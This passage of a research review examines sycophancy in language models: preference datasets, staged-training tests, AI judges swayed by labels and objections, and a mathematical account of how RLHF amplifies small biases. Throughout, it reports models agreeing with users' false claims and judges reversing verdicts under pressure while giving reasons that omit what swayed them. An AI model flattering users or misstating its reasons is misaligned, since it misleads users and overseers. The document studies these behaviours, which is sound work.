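In HH-RLHF, the gap was much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, as expected if annotators were rewarding good judgment. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger for the invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that preference data can reward sycophancy for particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions, but that annotators do not simply prefer agreement.

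The gaps in inappropriate agreement are small partly because few pairs could reveal a preference for or against it. In 80–87% of pairs, either both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did. When only one did, people chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted only to these pairs would add about 0.3 points to the reward for inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF and 0.2 in Chatbot Arena.

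That is close to the largest effects in Sharma and colleagues' regression, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Neither study completely isolates the effect of agreement. The agreeable answer in a pair may also have been more polite or more detailed, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not adjust for such differences.

People more consistently rejected unwarranted disagreement. When only one answer in a Chatbot Arena pair challenged the user without good reason, voters chose the other answer about 74% of the time. That preference is sensible, but a reward model trained on it might learn to give lower scores to any answer that challenges the user, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern about datasets with many valid claims, though they did not train a reward model to test it.

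### Why the three datasets may differ

Labellers had different roles in the three datasets. Crowd workers for HH-RLHF chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Visitors to Chatbot Arena had usually asked their own question, so those who were told they were wrong about a quarrel were voting on criticism of themselves. Community Alignment was designed to study how values differ, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest made annotators think more carefully about values when they chose.

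The users' attitudes support part of this explanation. The grader also judged how open each user seemed to disagreement, and the preference for agreeable answers was stronger among users who seemed closed to it. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of such users. Its users who invited criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable answer on invalid claims, with a gap of −3.5 points.

The datasets also differed in the answers being compared. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, and the more agreeable one may also be better in other ways. Community Alignment deliberately varied its answers, but in 70% of pairs the two were equally agreeable. The subjects differed too, with claims about the user's character or abilities in 37% of Community Alignment's conversations, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. Because the labellers judged different answers, we can't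 tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from the labellers themselves.

Community Alignment's average also combines opposing preferences. Its annotators in the United States favoured the more agreeable answer to invalid factual claims by 10.1 points, but favoured the less agreeable answer to contested claims about the user's own character or abilities by 14.2 points. These figures come from only 375 and 267 pairs, and from even fewer independent choices, because each choice among four answers produced three pairs.

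On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's +23.4 is unlikely to be due to chance, but Community Alignment's −2.3 could be. The paper reports only categories with more than 100 pairs, and even with 100, the margin of error on Chatbot Arena's figure would be at most 19 points. If about 70% of Community Alignment's pairs in this category were ties, as in the dataset overall, it would take around 2,000 pairs to distinguish −2.3 from zero. It is therefore safer to say that Community Alignment shows no clear preference for agreement on these claims than that its annotators penalised it.

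These results all depend on the AI grader, Gemini, which had to decide which moral claims were invalid. People reasonably disagree about that. Some voters who chose the agreeable answer may have shared the user's moral view, in which case their votes reflected disagreement with Gemini rather than a preference for flattery.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the grader's flags for inappropriate agreement with labels from three of the paper's authors, who labelled 299 answers and discussed their disagreements. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of the answers, and all 24 of its errors were false alarms. But the main results depend on a less reliable judgment, which of two answers is more agreeable. When two other AI models graded the same HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs, any two of the three graders agreed only 54–61% of the time (kappas of 0.29 to 0.41).

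The direction of the results was more consistent across graders than the individual verdicts were. The agreeability gap was positive in every dataset with all three graders, at 7 to 11 points in HH-RLHF, 9 to 10 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. Random grading errors would shrink these gaps, so the true gaps may be larger, unless the graders share a bias.

### Sycophancy before preference training

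Sycophantic preference labels matter less if models are already sycophantic before they learn from them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In the second, supervised fine-tuning, it imitates example answers, as GPT-3 did at the start of InstructGPT's training. It learns from preference labels in the third. OLMo and Tülu had a further stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards.

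The researchers gave each copy three tests:

- SycEval asks mathematical and medical questions, then argues against the model's answer. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- The opinion test, by Perez and colleagues, describes a user's background and views, then asks the model which side of an argument it supports. The score is how often it takes the user's side, so 50% is neutral.
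- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice, including on posts whose authors a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. The score combines how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's framing.

| Test | Model | Pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
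| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

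In every row, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was an increase of about 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on ELEPHANT, adding 27 to 35 points.

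The 92% figure is slightly too high for the opinion test, because half of all answers would match the user's view by chance. Measured from that 50% baseline, Tülu had 83% of its later lean towards the user's view before preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo on the opinion test, came after preference training, when the model was trained with automatically checkable rewards.

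Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal state that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how far each training example pointed towards agreement. On average, supervised fine-tuning examples scored about as high as preference examples in SmolLM3, higher in Tülu and lower in OLMo. There were also 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model were all used for supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the sycophantic examples in a model's training come from supervised fine-tuning.

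This evidence is weaker than the test scores. OLMo's two highest-scoring datasets consist of mathematics problems and Python exercises written around invented people, which are unlikely sources of sycophancy. The researchers note that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad", so the direction may partly measure a friendly tone.

Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages, because preference training depends on how the two answers in a pair differ. In all three models, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, so the preference data pushed towards whatever the direction measures, even though the test scores rose less than half the time.

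### How far the results of Yang and colleagues reach

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger AI models wrote much of the data for supervised fine-tuning, and that those models had been through preference training. A small model that imitates a sycophantic assistant will become sycophantic without seeing any preference labels. If the assistant became sycophantic because of human labels, those labels would still be the original cause. The developers of the stronger models have not published their full training recipes, so outsiders can't trace the sycophancy to its source.

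The three models are small by current standards, at 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently to preference training. The result also concerns a stage of training rather than human labels, and one of OLMo's preference datasets is called "llm_judged", which suggests that a model supplied at least some of the labels. For a purely human comparison, Yang and colleagues scored about 1,000 pairs of Reddit replies. The reply that Reddit users preferred scored higher on the sycophancy direction in 52–53% of pairs, only slightly above chance, though Reddit votes may not reflect what people want from a chatbot.

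### Where the two sides differ

The two sides disagree much less about the measurements than about how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from human preferences. Sharma and colleagues can accept that models are sycophantic before preference training, since they found this in Claude 2 and claimed only that human preferences were part of the cause. Yang and colleagues can accept that the preferred answers in many datasets are slightly more agreeable, since they found this in their own three models. The stronger claim, common in later work, that preference training is the main source of sycophancy does not fit the evidence well.

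Sycophancy did not rise in five of Yang and colleagues' nine comparisons, which is evidence against putting most of the blame on preference labels. The best available reply is that the earlier training data already carried the effects of someone else's preference labels. People who think preferences matter little have to explain why GPT-4o became much more sycophantic after OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence. They can answer that OpenAI changed several things at once and chose how much weight to give the ratings. Yang and colleagues want to shift responsibility from users' preferences to developers' decisions about training data.

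The findings of Bhattacharjee and colleagues fall between the two. Their figures suggest that HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena modestly reward unwarranted agreement and that Community Alignment gives it almost no reward, so the problem depends on the dataset, and a developer could check for it and reduce it. They also found causes of unwarranted agreement outside human labels, including the grading instructions for AI judges and the personal information in a prompt. Putting a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, without any further training.

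A more direct test would start with a model fine-tuned only on answers written by people. One copy would train on all the human preference labels, and another on the same labels without the pairs in which unwarranted agreement won. Any difference in sycophancy between the copies would be due to the removed pairs. None of these studies ran such a test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined human labels without training a model on them, and Yang and colleagues tested models that other developers had already trained.

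## How AI judges come to reward or show sycophancy

An AI judge can introduce sycophancy even when no human label rewards it. It may prefer answers that flatter the user or wrongly agree with them, as when AI judges chose flattering rewrites 75% to 85% of the time. It may also be sycophantic itself, changing its verdict because of an opinion, a label or an objection that someone shows it.

### Rubrics built around one value

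A rubric is the set of grading criteria in a judge's prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric about a desirable quality, such as supportiveness, can make a trained model more sycophantic. They started with 3,602 values from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations with AI, and deliberately looked for those likely to cause trouble.

Claude 4 Sonnet first rated how likely each value was to produce sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. The researchers kept 200 values that had high ratings and were used often. For each value, they showed Claude 20 pairs of answers and asked which one a judge who strongly prioritised that value would prefer. From the 50 values for which Claude most often picked the sycophantic answer, they chose 20 with different meanings, including empathy, courtesy and social harmony.

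Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one stressing the value and one stressing its opposite. The instructions for the first kind did not mention sycophancy, but some of the resulting rubrics came close to requiring it. The social harmony rubric, for example, favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps against each rubric, and another copy against a neutral judge. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored them from 1 to 5. The training method, GRPO, turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage by comparing it with the group's average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

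$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. After training, a separate grader measured inappropriate agreement on about 3,300 test messages.

| Rubric used in training | Average inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stresses the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Stresses the opposite | 36.93% |

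The gap between the two kinds of rubric was 2.95 percentage points, and it was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It had the same sign for all 20 values, which would have about a one in a million chance of happening if the rubrics made no difference and the comparisons were independent. The average gap was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was probably still growing when training ended.

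### How a reasonable line can reward agreement

Suppose a developer wants a friendly assistant and gives the judge this rubric: "Reward answers that are warm, build on the user's idea and leave the user more confident." A user is proud of concluding that an investment that falls by 50% and then rises by 50% returns to its original value, and wants help explaining this to a savings club.

Answer A praises the insight and drafts a lively opening for the talk. Answer B says kindly that this is a common trap, shows that £100 falls to £50 and then rises only to £75, and suggests building the talk around that surprise. A judge might score them like this:

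| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 5 | 4 |
| Builds on the user's idea | 5 | 2 |
| Leaves the user more confident | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

Agreeing with the user is the easiest way to meet two of the rubric's three criteria, and no criterion rewards accuracy, so the rubric can reward false statements without requiring them. It does no harm when the user's claim is true, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary requests might never notice the problem.

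If four of the model's eight answers resembled A and four resembled B, GRPO would give the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The advantages would be the same if B had scored 4 instead of 3, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. A slight preference for agreement can therefore affect training as much as a strong one, as long as the judge applies it consistently.

### What 20 hand-picked values can show

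Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that would cause sycophancy, so their experiment shows that a rubric can cause it, but not how often ordinary rubrics do. When they repeated the training with 20 randomly chosen values, the gap was positive for some, such as self-expression, and negative for others, such as clinical precision and realistic expectations. The effect seems to depend on whether a rubric's wording rewards agreement, and many values don't lead to such wording.

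The 2.95-point gap also compares two extremes. Few developers would tell a judge to reward the opposite of courtesy, so the neutral judge is a more realistic baseline. Compared with that baseline, stressing a value raised inappropriate agreement by only 2 points. Real rubrics usually combine several aims, including accuracy, which would probably weaken the effect further, though longer training might strengthen it.

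The model agreed inappropriately in about 38% of cases even after training with the neutral judge, so these rubrics explain only a small part of its sycophancy. A larger model might be less affected by a bad rubric because it recognises more false claims, or more affected because it learns to satisfy the rubric more efficiently. An experiment with a single 3-billion-parameter model can't show which is true.

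### Source and date labels

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether judges are swayed by information about an answer that is irrelevant to its quality. The study added false labels to the answers in 100 pairs of explanations from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. For example, some labels attributed an answer to a human expert, and others dated it to 1950. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair, then judged it again with the labels swapped.

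GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points. On the stories, the shifts were 16 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Gemini.

Both judges preferred answers labelled as human-written to those labelled as AI-written, by 4 to 6 points for explanations and 16 to 22 for stories. Labelling one explanation as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. Each test used 100 pairs, so chance could explain the smallest shifts but not the largest.

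The judges also had to give a short reason for each verdict. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned a label. They had been asked why the chosen answer was better, which encourages them to discuss content, but a developer who checked their reasons for signs of this bias would have found none.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and more labels. Gender and ethnicity had little effect. Calling one story's author educated and the other's uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points and Claude 3 Haiku's by 65, although Qwen mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons and Claude in 1.5%. When judging explanations, Qwen mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, although ethnicity hardly affected its choices there. A judge's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to what influenced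 its choices.

Whether a judge should ignore such labels depends on what it can check for itself. A reader who can't assess a medical explanation has good reason to trust it more if an expert wrote it. But a label can't change how well a story is written, and a model trained on preference data would learn nothing from the label about writing better answers.

### The same labels shown to people

People are also swayed by labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, showed the same pairs of texts to 556 people and 13 AI models. Each pair consisted of two retellings of a trivial incident on a bus, both in the same style, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau (in English translation) and one by GPT-4. The judges picked the version they thought matched the style better. The table shows how often they picked GPT-4's version.

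| Authorship labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Shift from correct to reversed | +13.7 points | +34.3 points |

People and AI models both favoured text labelled as human-written, but the labels shifted the models' preferences 2.5 times as much. All 13 models were more biased than people were on average. The effect on the models was about as large when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame does not explain it.

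One of the styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Queneau's version obeyed the rule, while GPT-4's broke it nine times. The AI models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% of the time when it was labelled as the work of a human author. Some justified the choice by praising the text for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often when they thought a person had written it, though only about 30 people saw each version of the labels.

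However, *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in a study of logical errors. In the study, 505 people and three AI models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated how logical news comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. People gave comments that contained a fallacy an average of 2.40 when there was no label and 3.35 when the label said a human had written them. The models gave similar ratings under every label.

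The models may have been steadier here because a fallacy is easier to identify than good style. Haverals and Martin also put a human label next to an AI label, which makes the contrast obvious, while Nahar and colleagues had the models rate one comment at a time. On this evidence, neither people nor AI judges are more easily swayed in general.

### Opinions and examples in the prompt

Some judges follow the opinion of a supposed majority. In one test, Lukassen and colleagues falsely told judges that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers, and in another that a well-known model had written the worse answer. Several of the eight typed decision models, the cheap judges that return only probabilities, sided with that answer. Across all the tests, the typed decision models were more biased than the ordinary language models from 2026.

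A developer can also influence a judge by accident, through the sample verdicts in its prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge's acceptance rate rose to 20–30 points above the human consensus when most of the sample verdicts were acceptances, but was in line with the consensus when they were skewed equally far towards rejection. The judge was therefore easier to make too lenient than too strict, at least with the moderate imbalances tested.

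### Objections to a verdict

AI judges often reverse a verdict when someone objects to it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks such as deciding whether an answer was unsafe or a text was AI-written. Repeating or slightly altering the prompt changed 2–9% of a judge's verdicts. Expressing mild doubt reversed 14% of yes-or-no verdicts at the first attempt, and falsely claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed reversed 32%.

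Repeating the false claim for ten turns reversed between 19% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the task. Another AI model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies reversed 62% to 91%. A judge that was otherwise consistent could still be easy to persuade. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts when the prompt was only repeated or altered, but it was the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure.

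When judges faced scripted objections, 56–63% of their reversals moved away from the correct label. The researchers see this as sycophancy overpowering accurate reassessment, but if a judge was right 60% of the time at first and then reversed verdicts at random, 60% of its reversals would also be away from the correct label, on average. The judges therefore seem to have given in with little regard to whether they were right, rather than being drawn towards errors by the objections.

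The test used difficult cases. On an ordinary sample for one task, the reversal rate under scripted objections was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader was just as effective. Nobody put the same objections to human annotators, so there is no human rate for comparison. Most judges that produce preference labels give one verdict and never receive a reply, so the weakness matters more in systems where users can appeal or where several models debate before a verdict.

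### Rubrics that put correctness first

Adding correctness as a fourth criterion would not be enough to fix the savings-club rubric. If A scored 1 for correctness and B scored 5, A would still win by 4.0 to 3.5, because its scores for warmth and encouragement would outweigh its low score for correctness. A safer rule would cap any answer that endorses a false claim at 2 points and use warmth only to choose among the rest.

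The closest test of this idea comes from 20 rubrics in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. Each stressed the opposite of one value, and most told the judge to reward accuracy or correction. On average, they reduced inappropriate agreement by just under one point compared with the neutral judge. Only the counterpart to empathy produced more inappropriate agreement than the neutral average, even though it told the judge to grade "primarily on factual accuracy and intellectual honesty". That could be chance, since each rubric's result had a margin of error of over 1.5 points. The average improvement may be small because the neutral judge already rewarded accuracy, or because a 3-billion-parameter model often couldn't identify false claims.

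Judges may also let an answer's pleasant tone raise its score for correctness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar halo effect in essay grading, where a general impression affected the scores for separate qualities. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect. This might help with flattering answers too, but the experiment didn't include any.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were substantially more consistent when they wrote a rubric for a question before comparing the answers. But consistency is only useful if the rubric is sound, and an AI model wrote the rubrics that made Llama more sycophantic.

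### Hiding who holds the opinion

Developers can eliminate the effect of source and date labels by removing them before judging. A user's opinion is harder to hide, because a judge has to see a claim to tell whether an answer handled it well. But developers can word the prompt so that it doesn't show the claim is the user's.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, came close to testing this. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then saw another model's reasoning for a different answer. In one condition, the user presented that reasoning as an objection. In the other, the model saw it side by side with its own answer and picked the more accurate one. The original answer was right in about half of the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

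| Model | Gave up a right answer: user objects | Side by side | Gave up a wrong answer: user objects | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |

All the models except GPT-4o mini gave up right answers less often in the side-by-side comparison than when the user objected, but they also corrected fewer of their mistakes. GPT-4.1 was hardly any better at telling good challenges from bad ones. The share of wrong answers it gave up exceeded the share of right answers it gave up by 25.5 points when the user objected and by 26.3 points side by side. Llama 3.3 improved a lot, with this gap growing from 11.3 to 26.3 points, and Llama 4 Scout also clearly improved.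 For the other six models, the gap changed by less than 4 points.

Hiding the user therefore makes most models less likely to change their judgements, but only some become more discerning. The comparison also changed the format from a conversation to a single prompt, so the user's presence may not explain the whole difference. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) similarly found that models judged people's posts more agreeably when replying to those people than when evaluating the posts independently.

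### Checking the claim first

A judge can also decide whether the user's claim is true before assessing how an answer treats it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader this way. On 99 test cases held out from its examples, it matched the verdict of five experts 92.9% of the time. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar judge, which labels the user's stance as true, false or unverifiable and scores how far each answer agrees with it. The judge receives the answers in random order, without the original labeller's preference.

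These judges were built to measure agreement in existing answers. Neither paper reports using one to train a model, or how much worse the same judge does without the check, so the benefit for preference labels is unknown. The method also depends on the judge recognising a false claim. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the graders to test trained models, they supplied a label for each claim's validity in advance, which works much like a reference answer.

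A judge given a reference answer still has to recognise a correct answer in different words. *FIGS* (2026) reran SycEval, one of the tests that Yang and colleagues used, on 400 replies. The test flagged 93 replies as sycophantic with GPT-4o as the grader, but only 40 of the same replies with Gemini 3.8 Flash and the same prompt. Some of the wrongly flagged replies had kept a correct answer but phrased or formatted it differently from the reference. In others, the model had corrected a wrong answer after the user objected. A judge that made the same mistakes while labelling training data would teach a model to ignore users who are right.

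## How optimisation enlarges a small bias in the labels

If labellers only slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, a model trained on their labels can still agree most of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how much such a preference grows during training, and when training reverses it. The analysis assumes an idealised form of RLHF, with unlimited labels and training that continues until it reaches the best possible result.

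### The original model, reweighted

RLHF balances a high average reward against staying close to the original model. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the ideal trained model gives that answer with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_\beta(x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability of giving the answer. Dividing by $Z_\beta$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the original model's answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

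The number $\beta$ measures optimisation pressure. It is the inverse of the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model, so a weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$, training leaves the model unchanged. If one answer scores one point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by 148 at $\beta = 5$.

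Suppose a user makes a false claim, and 30% of the original model's answers agree with it while 70% correct it. When labellers compare an agreeing answer with a correction, they prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives agreeing answers a reward gap of

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right) \approx 0.405$$

If nothing else affects the scores, each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The odds start at 30 to 70, or about 0.43. They rise to 0.64 at $\beta = 1$, where 39.1% of answers agree, and to 3.25 at $\beta = 5$, where 76.5% agree. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points.

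| Original share of agreeing answers | At $\beta = 1$ | At $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| 30% | 39.1% | 76.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 88.4% |

A $\beta$ of 5 is not extreme. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with a penalty weight of 0.04, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 25. At that value, the ideal model in the example would agree more than 99.9% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal result, so these figures show the limit of the effect rather than its likely size.

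A model trained only to maximise reward, without any penalty, would always give the answer labellers prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of labellers who prefer one answer by 51% to 49%. With the usual penalty, the model reproduces the labellers' split only if $\beta$ is 1 and the original model gave both answers equally often, as in the middle cell of the table's last row.

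Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with one that encourages varied answers. In two small models, this reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% and 41%. Matching the labellers' preferences makes sense for questions of taste, such as whether to suggest tea or coffee. It would not solve the problem of biased labels, because the model would still endorse a false claim as often as the labellers preferred it to.

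### What decides the direction

The same reasoning applies to any feature $g$ of an answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the feature's average by

$$E_\beta[g] - E_0[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_\beta}$$

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have a higher $e^{\beta r}$. It depends only on the original model's answers and their scores, so a developer could in principle estimate the effect before training.

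For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as agreement, the formula becomes a comparison of two groups. Let $p$ be the original share of agreeing answers, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing answers and corrections. The change in the share is

$$p_\beta - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_\beta}$$

Agreement increases if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$ and decreases if it is smaller. The change is small when a model almost always or almost never agrees, because the factor $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. It is 0.21 when 30% of answers agree, but only 0.01 when 1% do. This partly protects a model that rarely agrees, though enough optimisation pressure still raises its agreement from 1% to 7.1%. A model that is already sycophantic before preference training, as many seem to be, lacks this protection.

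When the pressure is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average reward. As $\beta$ grows, the highest-scoring answers gain weight, and a few of them can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Agreement starts at 30% and rises to 49% at $\beta = 1$, but falls to 39% at $\beta = 2$ and to under 10% at $\beta = 3$, where each correction that scores 3 has about 400 times the weight of an agreeing answer.

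If corrections score higher on average but the reward model gives a few sycophantic answers exceptionally high scores, light training will reduce sycophancy and heavy training will increase it. A developer who checked a model early in training could therefore wrongly conclude that its sycophancy would keep falling.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection, which Sharma and colleagues used, applies optimisation pressure without further training by keeping the highest-scoring of $N$ answers. If $U$ is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, the average of a feature changes by

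$$N\, \mathrm{Cov}_0\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

The structure is the same as before, with $N$ as the pressure, but $U$ depends on an answer's rank, not the size of its lead. In the example where agreement always scores 0.405 points more, an agreeing answer wins whenever at least one of the $N$ answers agrees. With four answers, the chance of that is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. That chance would be the same whether labellers had preferred agreement 51% of the time or 99%.

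In practice, answers also differ in other ways that affect their scores, so a small preference for agreement wouldn't decide every choice. Its effect depends on how large the gap is compared with the ordinary spread of scores.

### How labels create the gap

A mixed pair contains one answer that agrees with the user's false claim and one that corrects it. These are the comparisons in which labellers choose directly between agreement and correction. Shapira and colleagues summarise them with a mixed-pair statistic, which under the Bradley–Terry model is

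$$B(x) = E\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing answer $y_1$ to the correction $y_0$, and the average covers all mixed pairs for the prompt. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers' preferences exactly, $B$ equals the gap in average reward. In the main example, $B$ is 0.405.

The statistic $B$ averages log-odds, not votes, so rare but strong preferences can influence it heavily. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other tenth win only 1% of the time because they endorse the user's mistake in a way that labellers find dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but $B$ is about −0.09, so agreeing answers have the lower average reward.

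Counting votes would therefore predict the wrong direction for very light training but the right one for stronger training. At $\beta = 1$, the model almost never gives the dangerous answers, but it gives the other agreeing answers more often, and total agreement rises from 30% to 37%. Neither the vote count nor the average reward correctly predicts the direction at every level of optimisation pressure.

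Real preferences may also not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Labellers as a group may prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but Z to X, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with inconsistent preferences in which $B$ is +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that the gap is positive when $B$ is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if all win rates lie between 10% and 90%, a $B$ of 0.405 is enough as long as the reward model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

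Including users from both sides of a debate doesn't remove this kind of bias, because labellers may reward agreement with whichever side the user takes. The reward model then learns to favour agreement itself.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests. In these prompts, the user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

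On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models. On the other 60–70%, the correcting answers scored higher, so light optimisation should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

The researchers next applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3 whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. As $N$ increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others. This direction follows almost mathematically from the scores, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and to choose the answers. However, the test also shows that a gap measured on purpose-written answers predicts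 how selection changes sycophancy in another model's ordinary answers.

A Llama model that was also trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the one that was only fine-tuned. This agrees with the theory, but it is a single comparison between two finished models.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The instruction to support the user may have made answers more confident or encouraging, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. They also list a prompt template in which the user suggests the correct answer, where agreeing is not a fault. The figure is probably too high if it includes those prompts. The reward models are also small and no longer new, so current commercial ones may do better or worse.

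### People who label answers to their own prompts

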